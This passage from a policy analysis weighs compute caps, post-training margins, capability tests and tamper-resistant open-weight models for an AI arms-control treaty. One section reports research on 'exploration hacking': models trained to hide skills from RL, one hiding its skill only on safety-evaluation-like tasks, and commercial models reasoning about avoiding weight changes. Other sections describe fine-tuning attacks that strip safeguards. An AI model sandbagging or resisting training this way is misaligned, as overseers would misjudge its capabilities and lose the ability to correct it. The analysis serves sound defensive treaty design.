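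Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, questions both halves of this comparison. The RL evidence consists of slopes read off a few points on OpenAI's charts, so Epoch AI would treat the 10,000-fold figure with caution. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total. In one published comparison of RL methods, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one per tenfold increase in compute. If the slope of o1's curve doubled, raising its score from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times. But the comparison of methods used far less compute than o1, so the same improvement may not carry over.

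Epoch AI also argues that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls by very roughly a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took about 43 million tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from December 2025. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Cheaper inference makes it easier for a state to use inference in place of RL, but Epoch AI notes that RL also lets a model perform tasks that its predecessor could not do with any amount of inference.

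### Reading a scaling curve

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to RL more directly. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and combined the best choices into a recipe that they call ScaleRL. They tested each model on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training and fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

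R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after RL with compute C. R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches with unlimited RL. At C_mid the model has made half of its eventual gain, and a larger B makes the climb steeper. Suppose that R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1:

| RL compute | Score |
|---|---|
| A tenth of C_mid | 24% |
| C_mid | 40% |
| 10 times C_mid | 56% |
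| 100 times C_mid | 59.6% |

The first two tenfold increases in the table add 16 points each, and the third adds fewer than 4. A small covert run can be nearly useless or nearly as good as a large one, depending on where it falls on the curve.

Khatri and colleagues fitted ScaleRL's curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later scores closely followed the prediction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics but varied more in programming and planning. Most runs also end long before the curve flattens, so developers often can't tell where performance would level off.

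The ceiling depends on the method. In one test by Khatri and colleagues, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a state with a poor method might use a lot of compute and still fall short. The base model also matters. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Shen and colleagues found that among models of the same size, those with more pre-training started higher and improved faster under RL, both in chess and in a smaller test on mathematics.

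A serious treaty violation requires less compute when a better base model becomes available. Leading companies' RL budgets could keep growing even as the compute a state needs to reach a fixed, dangerous level of capability shrinks.

### Whether a violation has to be that large

Companies spend heavily on RL because they compete to have the best product. A state may only need a model as capable as last year's best, and it can learn from what the leaders have already tried. Denain and Wu expect followers to skip many experiments because ideas spread through publications and rumours, and because followers can train on the leaders' outputs. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research compute to final training runs than OpenAI did, as expected if it needed fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive. Being a follower also doesn't guarantee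 low spending, since Cursor was one and still spent a great deal on Composer.

Training a model for a narrow goal may take less compute than training it for a general one. Ord's earlier essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains why by comparing how much a model can learn from each token. Late in pre-training, each token still provides about 3 bits of information. In RL with a pass-or-fail grade, a whole attempt provides at most 1 bit. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pre-training. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits per attempt, because a failure that was already likely provides little information.

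These are upper limits on what a model can learn, and graders that give partial credit can raise them. Ord suspects that the scarcity of information mainly limits how broadly a model improves. A model can become very good at the tasks it practises without improving much at others, so a developer who wants a broadly better model has to train it on many kinds of task. A state that wants one skill can leave out most of that training. Cursor's budget is only a rough guide to what such a state would need, because software engineering across large codebases takes many skills.

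Better methods will also let states do more with the same compute, fast enough to affect where a treaty should set its caps. A large RL run still consists mostly of inference, so inspectors may find a busy data centre without recognising that it is being used for training. Composer's continued pre-training is a partial exception, because it works like ordinary pre-training, which detectors recognise far more reliably. However, Cursor hasn't disclosed how much of the added compute it used for continued pre-training.

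### When the hopeful argument would hold

Suppose that a capability becomes dangerous once a model reaches a score R\*, somewhere between its starting score and the ceiling. Rearranging the scaling curve gives the RL compute needed to get there:

$$C^{*} = C_{\text{mid}} \left( \frac{R^{*} - R_0}{A - R^{*}} \right)^{1/B}.$$

The hopeful argument holds for that capability if C\* is larger than any run that inspectors would probably miss. With the numbers from the example, reaching a dangerous level of 58% takes 19 times C_mid. If a better base model or recipe raises the ceiling from 60% to 70% and changes nothing else, reaching the same level takes only 3.2 times C_mid, about a sixth as much compute. The formula is also useful only if a score measures the capability well, which is doubtful for something like skill in a biology laboratory.

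The argument that growing reinforcement learning budgets restore detectability is most plausible for broad ability at long tasks, the kind that worries MIRI. To build this ability, a state would have to train on many subjects, each attempt would be long, and extra inference could not fully replace the training. The argument is least plausible for a narrow skill that a base model nearly has and a program can grade. For example, R1-Zero's improvement in mathematics took about a sixth of the compute that MIRI's cap allows.

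The treaty's rules would also affect whether the argument holds. If the list of permitted models closes when the treaty takes effect, states can improve their training recipes but not the models they start from. If developers can keep releasing stronger open models, C\* will tend to fall with each release. Inspectors would also have to count rollouts as training and add up compute across sites and over a year or more. Otherwise, even a run as large as Composer 2's could pass as several small ones.

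Cursor could provide the most useful missing evidence by publishing Composer 2's scores at different points in training. If the model had made most of its gain after 10²³ FLOP of training, the argument that growing budgets restore detectability would fail for programming. If its score was still close to Kimi K2.5's at that point, a state would have good reason to think a run small enough to hide was not worth the risk.

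## Setting compute caps with a margin for post-training

Inspectors will probably miss some covert runs, so a treaty's compute cap has to allow for them. A cap is low enough only if a model trained within it would stay safe after as much further training as a state could do in secret. Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute, so a cap that is low enough in its first year may be too high by its fifth.

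### The margin as a formula

Let C_danger be the training compute at which today's methods would produce a model with the capability that the treaty aims to prevent. The cap then has to satisfy

$$C_{\text{cap}} \times G \times A^{t} \le C_{\text{danger}}.$$

G is the largest gain from post-training that inspectors could miss, expressed as a multiple of pre-training compute (a compute-equivalent gain). A is the factor by which algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability each year. The cap has to last t years.

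Suppose that C_danger is 10²⁶ FLOP, G is 10, A is 3 and the cap has to last five years. Five years of progress contribute a factor of 3⁵ = 243, and hidden post-training contributes another factor of 10, for a total of 2,430. The cap can then be at most 10²⁶ / 2,430, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP. That would rule out even a small model like the one in the European Commission's worked example, which has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. If the treaty also froze research, so that A was 1, the cap could be 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the pre-training compute of Kimi K2.

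The next table keeps C_danger at 10²⁶ and G at 10, and varies the other two inputs. The caps are in FLOP.

| Yearly progress (A) | Cap that lasts 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (research frozen) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ |
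| 60 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

A single H100 performs 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations in about 13 seconds, so no fixed cap could last five years at the fastest rate of progress. The treaty would have to slow research or keep lowering the cap.

Only one of the four inputs, t, is a choice. Researchers can estimate A from past models, though with wide error, and they have measured G for some techniques and tasks. Nobody knows C_danger, and the 10²⁶ used here is illustrative. A tenfold error in C_danger or G shifts the cap tenfold, but an error in A compounds each year. Doubling A from 3 to 6 lowers a five-year cap by a factor of 32.

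A value of 10 for G is at least reasonable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists gains of 5 to 30 for most single post-training techniques and of roughly 10 for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. But G varies greatly between tasks, and InstructGPT's gain at following instructions was more than 3,900. A careful negotiator would estimate G and C_danger separately for each dangerous capability and adopt the lowest resulting cap. G also depends on how large a training run must be for inspectors to detect it. If they could reliably catch any run above 10²² FLOP, G would be the gain from a run just below that size, and the cap could be higher.

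### Models that are already above the cap

The formula describes a new model trained at the cap. For an older model that the treaty leaves in use, actual training compute replaces C_cap, and later changes to the cap cannot reduce it. Because the model's pre-training is finished, only progress in post-training can still improve it. Epoch AI lists only one yearly figure for such progress, a factor of 3, an informal estimate that the AI company Anthropic gave without explanation.

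With these numbers, Kimi K2 starts at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a hidden tenfold gain takes it to the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁵. The remaining margin is a factor of about 3, which would last 13 months. MIRI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its margin would last about eight months. A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP would have no margin from the start.

These dates are only illustrative, because they depend on the guess about C_danger and because OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss seems to have added much less than a factor of 10 in biology and cybersecurity. They still show that a low cap on new models doesn't restrict the strongest old ones. A treaty has to rely on its separate limit on post-training for those models, and on inspectors' ability to enforce it.

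### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The figure of 3 a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It covers only pre-training, and only models from 2012 to 2023, but MIRI's draft treaty still relies on it. A 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which Epoch AI lists, also comes to 3 a year. Most other recent estimates are higher:

| Source | Yearly factor | Range | What it measures |
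|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | Mostly pre-training, most capable models |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | One analyst's guess for all training |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 | Matching an earlier model, 2023–2025 |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that, among models built in the same way, capability S rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

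$$S = k \ln F + b.$$

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of

$$A = e^{\Delta b / k}.$$

With an average k of 0.168 and a Δb of 0.297, estimated progress is e^1.77, or a factor of about 6 a year. The estimate of k is the weak point because it comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, while using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

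The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the analyst expected 20-fold.

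Some of those lines are based on two or three models, and the estimates vary widely. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* reports a yearly factor of 2 at one level of the index and nearly 30,000 at the level just below it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, thinks the method overestimates catch-up, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, but he agrees that a factor of 3 a year is too low. The analysis also scores reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute when the models run.

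Most of the disagreement is about what to count. A developer that is catching up can train on the outputs of the model it wants to match, and it knows from the start that the goal is reachable. Ho and colleagues excluded models distilled in this way, while MIRI included them. MIRI also compares models after post-training but mostly counts only their pre-training compute. Its figures therefore already include some of the gain that G represents, so combining them with a G of 10 counts that part twice.

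### Which rate applies under a treaty

All these rates come from years when training runs were growing quickly, and a treaty would stop that growth. Epoch AI argues that many of the measured gains come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. In one set of experiments, replacing an older type of network with a transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A researcher limited to small runs would benefit less from methods like this.

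New methods may also be harder to find under a cap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances. Both findings suggest that A would fall below its historical value if inspectors enforced the cap. The evidence is limited, though, because the scaling experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap on pre-training.

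However, Epoch AI thinks that better data may account for most of the measured progress. Developers can produce much of this data by running an existing model, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. A state could have a permitted model write and check worked examples for years without starting a training run.

The right value of A probably depends on the capability. If a strong closed model already has the dangerous skill, a state that can query the model can catch up by copying it, so a rate of 10 or more seems prudent. If no model has the skill, as with superintelligence, the state has nothing to copy, and the lower estimates for progress at the frontier are a better guide.

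Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the old rate. One such discovery could, with little warning, use up a margin based on steady progress by a factor of 3 a year.

### MIRI's reasons for 10²⁴ and 10²³

MIRI did not derive its thresholds from a formula like this one. It would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them before training. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but that doesn't translate into a list of things the model can do. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

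MIRI therefore argues for caution, because it thinks current frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it but may be close to some dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below the compute used to train several strong open models of 2025, and MIRI estimates that a training run of that size costs around a million dollars.

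The cap is also meant to allow for progress made during the one or two years that MIRI expects to pass before the treaty starts. By the formula, with G at 10 and no further progress, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is safe if C_danger is at least 10²⁵ FLOP. After two years of progress at a factor of 3 a year, C_danger would have to be at least 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a factor of 20 a year, it would have to be at least 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 40 times the value assumed in the example.

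MIRI wants to hold A close to 1 once the treaty is in force. The draft restricts research on more efficient training, and its list of approved techniques is meant to keep new methods out of monitored runs. Scher and colleagues explain that without such restrictions, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch would shrink by a factor of 3 each year. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a fifteenth of a single H100 after five years. If the restrictions worked imperfectly and A was 1.5, the example would give a five-year cap of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which happens to be close to MIRI's number.

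The lower cap of 10²³ FLOP exists because people will keep using the larger, older models. That is a good reason for a separate limit, but it doesn't determine what that limit should be. MIRI lists the effect of post-training as one of the uncertainties about compute thresholds, but doesn't estimate how much a run of 10²³ FLOP could add. The draft describes its numerical thresholds as best guesses that need further study.

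MIRI calls the choice a gamble, and it involves two bets. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts. The second is that 10²² FLOP, below which nobody has to report a run, will remain too little even with whatever people discover through illicit research. The second bet gets riskier every year that such research continues.

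The draft treaty lets officials change the thresholds. The head of its technical body can change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approves it. Either country can therefore block a permanent reduction.

### Objections to a low cap

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid training new models as large as ones that companies already sell and the public already downloads. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below the strength of existing fleets and required the signatories to scrap dozens of large warships. The precedent supports setting a limit below the current maximum, but the naval powers destroyed their excess ships, while MIRI's draft leaves the larger models in use. Those models are the best starting points for covert post-training.

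A low cap also prevents people from training useful models. MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would forgo a huge amount of value, and says the aim is to allow the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise catastrophic risk. Its draft reduces the loss by letting people keep the models they already have and letting the technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Even so, anyone who thinks C_danger is far above 10²⁶ FLOP will see most of this loss as unnecessary, and no current measurement could prove them wrong.

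The most damaging objection is that compute tracks capability only loosely. MIRI's own analysis of catch-up contains a good example. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B and, about seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took roughly a tenth of the training compute, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The newer model did better on the benchmarks. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. (The newer model writes out its reasoning at length and costs more to run, so training compute doesn't tell the whole story.)

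Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, likewise concludes that more efficient algorithms could allow a run that complies with an arms control treaty to produce the outcome that the treaty's threshold was meant to prevent. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run is visible before the model is finished, but does not defend compute as a permanent measure of capability.

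Daley also expects the choice of threshold to be political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a result from seismology. Negotiators over a compute cap would have even more room to disagree. Using the estimates above, a government that wants a loose two-year cap can cite progress of 3× a year and propose 10²⁴ FLOP, while one that wants a strict cap can cite 60× a year and propose 1/400 of that.

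### Testing permitted models instead

Negotiators could avoid much of this guesswork by having the permitted models tested. Testers would post-train each model as hard as a determined state might, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure its resulting capabilities. This test doesn't require an estimate of C_danger, and it replaces an assumed G with a measured one for the capability tested.

Such tests can't replace a cap on new training, because testers need a finished model. They suit the older models that a cap doesn't cover. If a thorough test cost $1 million per model in each field, testing the 50 to 100 such models that existed in mid-2025 in three fields would cost $150 million to $300 million, which the governments behind such a treaty could afford. The tests might require more post-training than the treaty allows, but MIRI's draft permits exceptions for safety evaluations. The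 testers would then have to guard any dangerous model they created.

If a model fails a test before its release, its developer can keep the weights private. If the weights are already public, inspectors mainly learn which base model to worry about. A model that passes might also fail two years later, if a better training method gets more out of it. A treaty could require models to fall well short of the dangerous level and repeat the tests every year, but the size of that margin would again depend on a guess about progress in post-training.

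### Models that resist reinforcement learning

A test can also understate how capable a model could become. In RL, a model learns only from its own attempts, so RL can't strengthen a skill that the model never shows. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies models that deliberately exploit this. The term means that a model alters its attempts during RL to influence how the training changes it.

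To find out whether this is possible, the researchers trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model to hide a specific skill, then tried to restore it with RL. On a test of writing efficient code for AI chips, a version that had only been told to do badly recovered within 100 steps of RL, but a version trained to do badly had not recovered after more than 500. Another version hid its programming skill only when the task looked like part of a safety evaluation. It passed about 20% of test cases on those tasks and 65% on others, and RL hardly changed its score on the evaluation-like tasks. In a similar set-up with biology questions, accuracy fell even though RL rewarded correct answers.

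An evaluator who relied on RL alone would have concluded that these models lacked the skills. The evaluator would then underestimate G in the formula and set the cap too high. If the evaluator estimates a gain of 5 and the real gain is 50, the cap will be ten times too high.

The same experiments give some reassurance. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples restored the hidden skills quickly, because it doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps. In programming, examples from a much smaller model were enough to restore normal performance in about 100 steps. A second AI model reading the outputs could reliably distinguish models hiding a skill from weaker models performing at full ability.

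Jang and colleagues also looked for the behaviour in leading commercial models. Those models rarely showed it when told only that they were in RL training. When the prompt included detailed information and an explicit strategy, some reasoned about avoiding changes to their weights and gave worse answers. Deliberate resistance by the model therefore seems a small problem for tests today, though it could grow as models learn more about how developers train them.

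For a treaty, the more immediate risk is that a developer trains a model to hide a skill before submitting it for approval, which Jang and colleagues acknowledge is a possible misuse. They tested only one family of fairly small models and one RL method, so a stronger training effort might recover more of a hidden skill, while a larger model might hide its skills better. Testers should at least combine RL with supervised fine-tuning and have someone examine the model's attempts. This combination will be weakest for skills that no trusted model has yet shown, because testers may have no good examples to train the model on.

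## Tamper-resistant base models as a condition for open release

A capability test comes too late if a model's weights are already public, because anyone who has them can keep training the model. A treaty could therefore let developers publish weights only if adding a capability that the treaty aims to prevent would take more than a set amount of training compute. In a treaty like MIRI's draft, a natural threshold is 10²² FLOP, because nobody has to report runs smaller than that.

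The condition requires a model to be tamper-resistant, meaning that its safeguards or gaps in knowledge persist when someone who holds the weights trains it further. Models can only be tamper-resistant to a degree. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome.

### What a safeguard is meant to protect

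Developers who work on tamper resistance have one or more of these aims:

- the model should keep refusing dangerous requests;
- the model should stay ignorant of a subject that its developer removed or left out;
- the model should be expensive to train further for any purpose.

Refusals that survive further training would help against ordinary misuse but do little against covert post-training, since a model that stops refusing has gained no new capability. Ignorance that survives further training is more useful to a treaty, especially in biology, where much depends on specific facts. It offers less protection in programming or AI research, because a developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model for ordinary work. Casper and colleagues leave open whether developers can filter out knowledge of offensive hacking while keeping knowledge of defensive cybersecurity.

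Making all further training harder would address covert post-training most directly, because it would slow reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning on text. But it would remove one of the main reasons for publishing weights. A hospital fine-tuning a model on its discharge letters would face the same obstacle as a state training one to help develop a weapon.

### Training against simulated tampering

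Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and used a simpler method to suppress its knowledge of a dangerous field. They then repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to recover that knowledge, where a step is one update of the weights. After each round of simulated attacks, they adjusted the original weights so that such attacks would work less well. With θ for the weights, the training minimises

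$$\lambda_1\, L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta),$$

averaged over the simulated attacks. L_resist is high when an attack has recovered the suppressed knowledge, L_keep is high when the model has lost general ability, and the two λs set the balance between them.

After 750 rounds, Tamirisa and colleagues tested the resulting model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, typically 500 steps long. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of specialist facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of text on the forbidden subject but does not simulate an attacker. Scores are percentages.

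| Field | WMDP, no safeguard | WMDP, RMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no safeguard | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

RMU had cut the biology score to 31.2% before the attacks, so fine-tuning restored most of what RMU had suppressed. TAR resisted the attacks much better, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points on average. A developer would be reluctant to publish a model with that loss, and users would have good reason to prefer an older model without it.

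TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests to the TAR model succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. In both sets of tests, the attackers fine-tuned on examples, so the results don't show how well TAR would resist RL.

Research on making further training take more resources is at an earlier stage. Tamirisa and colleagues cite a 2023 method for an older type of language model and a later one for small image models. Both methods block particular harmful tasks rather than training in general. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) cites newer research on controlling how quickly a model learns from further training, including a paper on the limits of such control.

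### Filtering the pre-training data

Unlearning tries to suppress something the model already knows. A developer can instead remove the relevant text before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

The full filter had two stages. First, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words, such as "pathogen". A small model trained on expert-labelled papers then selected which flagged documents to remove. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. Even the version that used the most compute needed less than 1% as much as the training itself.

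On a version of the WMDP biology test designed to prevent lucky guesses, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. In a harder format, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, filtering reduced the score from 36% to 24%, about chance. Average scores on general tests hardly changed (56.1% without filtering and 55.5% with it).

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens from papers on the forbidden subjects, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pre-training. Further training on ordinary text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly reversed the effects of the unlearning method they used for comparison.

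A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. An unlearning method reduced this ability, but none of the defences withstood every combination of attacks. The models were also weak by current standards, and the tests covered only written knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. If an article about crops contains two sentences on vaccines, a document filter might have to keep those sentences or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an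 unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned. To measure separately how much text an attacker would need to teach it the missing knowledge, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the attacker needed 13 times as much text against token removal as against RMU, but only 1.5 times as much against document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. The two studies used different subjects and different measures of recovery, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

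Larger models also recovered with less fine-tuning relative to their pre-training compute. This is a problem for a treaty, because the largest open models are the ones a state would want.

### What later tests found

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) warns that evaluations can easily make these defences look more durable than they are. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who introduce a defence often claim it resists thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while in tests by other researchers the best methods withstand several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result for filtering also comes from the team that built the models.

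*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far of how well refusals withstand tampering. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 attempts to find good settings for each pairing of model and method. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that kept the model's general ability within 10% of its original level. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, including five with special defences such as TAR. Treaty drafters therefore can't assume that refusals will last in any published model. The study did not focus on removed knowledge, so it provides little evidence about filtering.

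Resistance to fine-tuning also solves only part of the problem, because people who run a model themselves may be able to misuse it without changing its weights, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues.

Developers rarely publish tests of how their own models behave after tampering. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers thoroughly evaluate their models after removing the safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. A treaty would therefore have to create the testing regime as well as the standard. If the standard were a fixed number of fine-tuning steps on a published dataset, developers could build superficial safeguards that pass the test but fail against other attacks, so inspectors would need attacks and data that developers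 hadn't seen.

### Resistance measured in compute

The formula 6ND converts the *Deep Ignorance* result into the unit that a compute treaty uses:

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

MIRI's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP is about 800 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. In their own pre-training, O'Brien and colleagues repeated some calculations to save memory, which brought the measured total to about 8.3 operations per weight and token. At that rate, the threshold would still be about 570 times the fine-tuning compute. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour.

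The next table adds three other cases. For TAR, it assumes the same number of tokens per step as in *Deep Ignorance*. The last two rows are hypothetical, because nobody has tested a filtered model of Kimi K2's size.

| Training withstood | FLOP | Factor below 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| TAR: 500 steps, 8 billion parameters | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 13,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance*: 305 million tokens, 6.9 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 800 |
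| The same tokens, 32 billion active parameters | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 170 |
| The same share of pre-training (0.055%), Kimi K2 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 6 |

The last row is a high estimate of the compute needed for recovery, since Rathi and Radford found that larger models recover with a smaller share of their pre-training compute. Even this estimate is below the threshold, so no published result supports the claim that restoring the missing knowledge would take a run large enough to report.

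A run of 10²² FLOP might still fail. O'Brien and colleagues stopped after 305 million tokens, so their result is a lower limit on resistance to that attack. A different attack might work sooner, as they acknowledge, while more of the same training might add little. With 10²² FLOP, a state could train the 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens, but it would run out of suitable text long before it used up the permitted compute. The specialist papers in the test came to only about 150 million tokens, which the researchers used twice.

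FLOP is therefore a poor measure of how much filtering hinders an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also think dangerous material would be harder to assemble than these relatively harmless substitutes, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

Once removing a safeguard takes as much compute as training a comparable model from scratch, a stronger safeguard gives no further protection. The 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP to train, so the condition's threshold of 10²² FLOP would be about a third of its training compute. For Kimi K2, the same threshold is only 0.3% of pre-training compute. The condition is therefore less demanding for large models as a share of training compute, but developers would still need methods several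 times stronger than any they have demonstrated.

### Whether delay is enough

Filtering was designed mainly to prevent misuse by ordinary users of open models, and a state has advantages they lack. Its laboratories may hold unpublished research, and its scientists can write worked examples and check the model's answers. If one of its own companies made the model, the state may also have access to the text that was filtered out or to a version trained without filtering. A cost of $200,000 would stop some small groups but not a government.

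A state might not need to restore the missing knowledge, because it could give the filtered model relevant documents to work from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such documents could read them without a model's help. But an agent that can read thousands of papers might save experts a lot of time. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how well a filtered model with a search tool compares with an unfiltered one on complex tasks.

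Filtering pre-training data can delay a violation, making it more expensive and easier to notice. A state would probably have to restore the missing knowledge before RL could help, which means collecting specialist text and training on it much as in pre-training. Detectors recognise this kind of training more reliably than they recognise RL, and the extra specialists involved might disclose the work. These advantages help only if the run takes place where inspectors have access, or if whistleblowers have a safe way to report it.

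Filtering training data would hardly delay a state that wants a model for programming or AI research, because developers can't leave those skills out of their models. Even in biology, the benefits depend on how precise the filter is. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, apparently with little effect on its biology skills, but Rathi and Radford's filtered model scored near chance on medical exams, too low to be useful to a doctor. O'Brien and colleagues removed a narrower subject and saw no loss in general capabilities. Filtering that narrowly takes less than 1% of training compute, so it is probably worth requiring for new open models, as long as the treaty doesn't relax its limits on post-training in return.

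### Models that are already public

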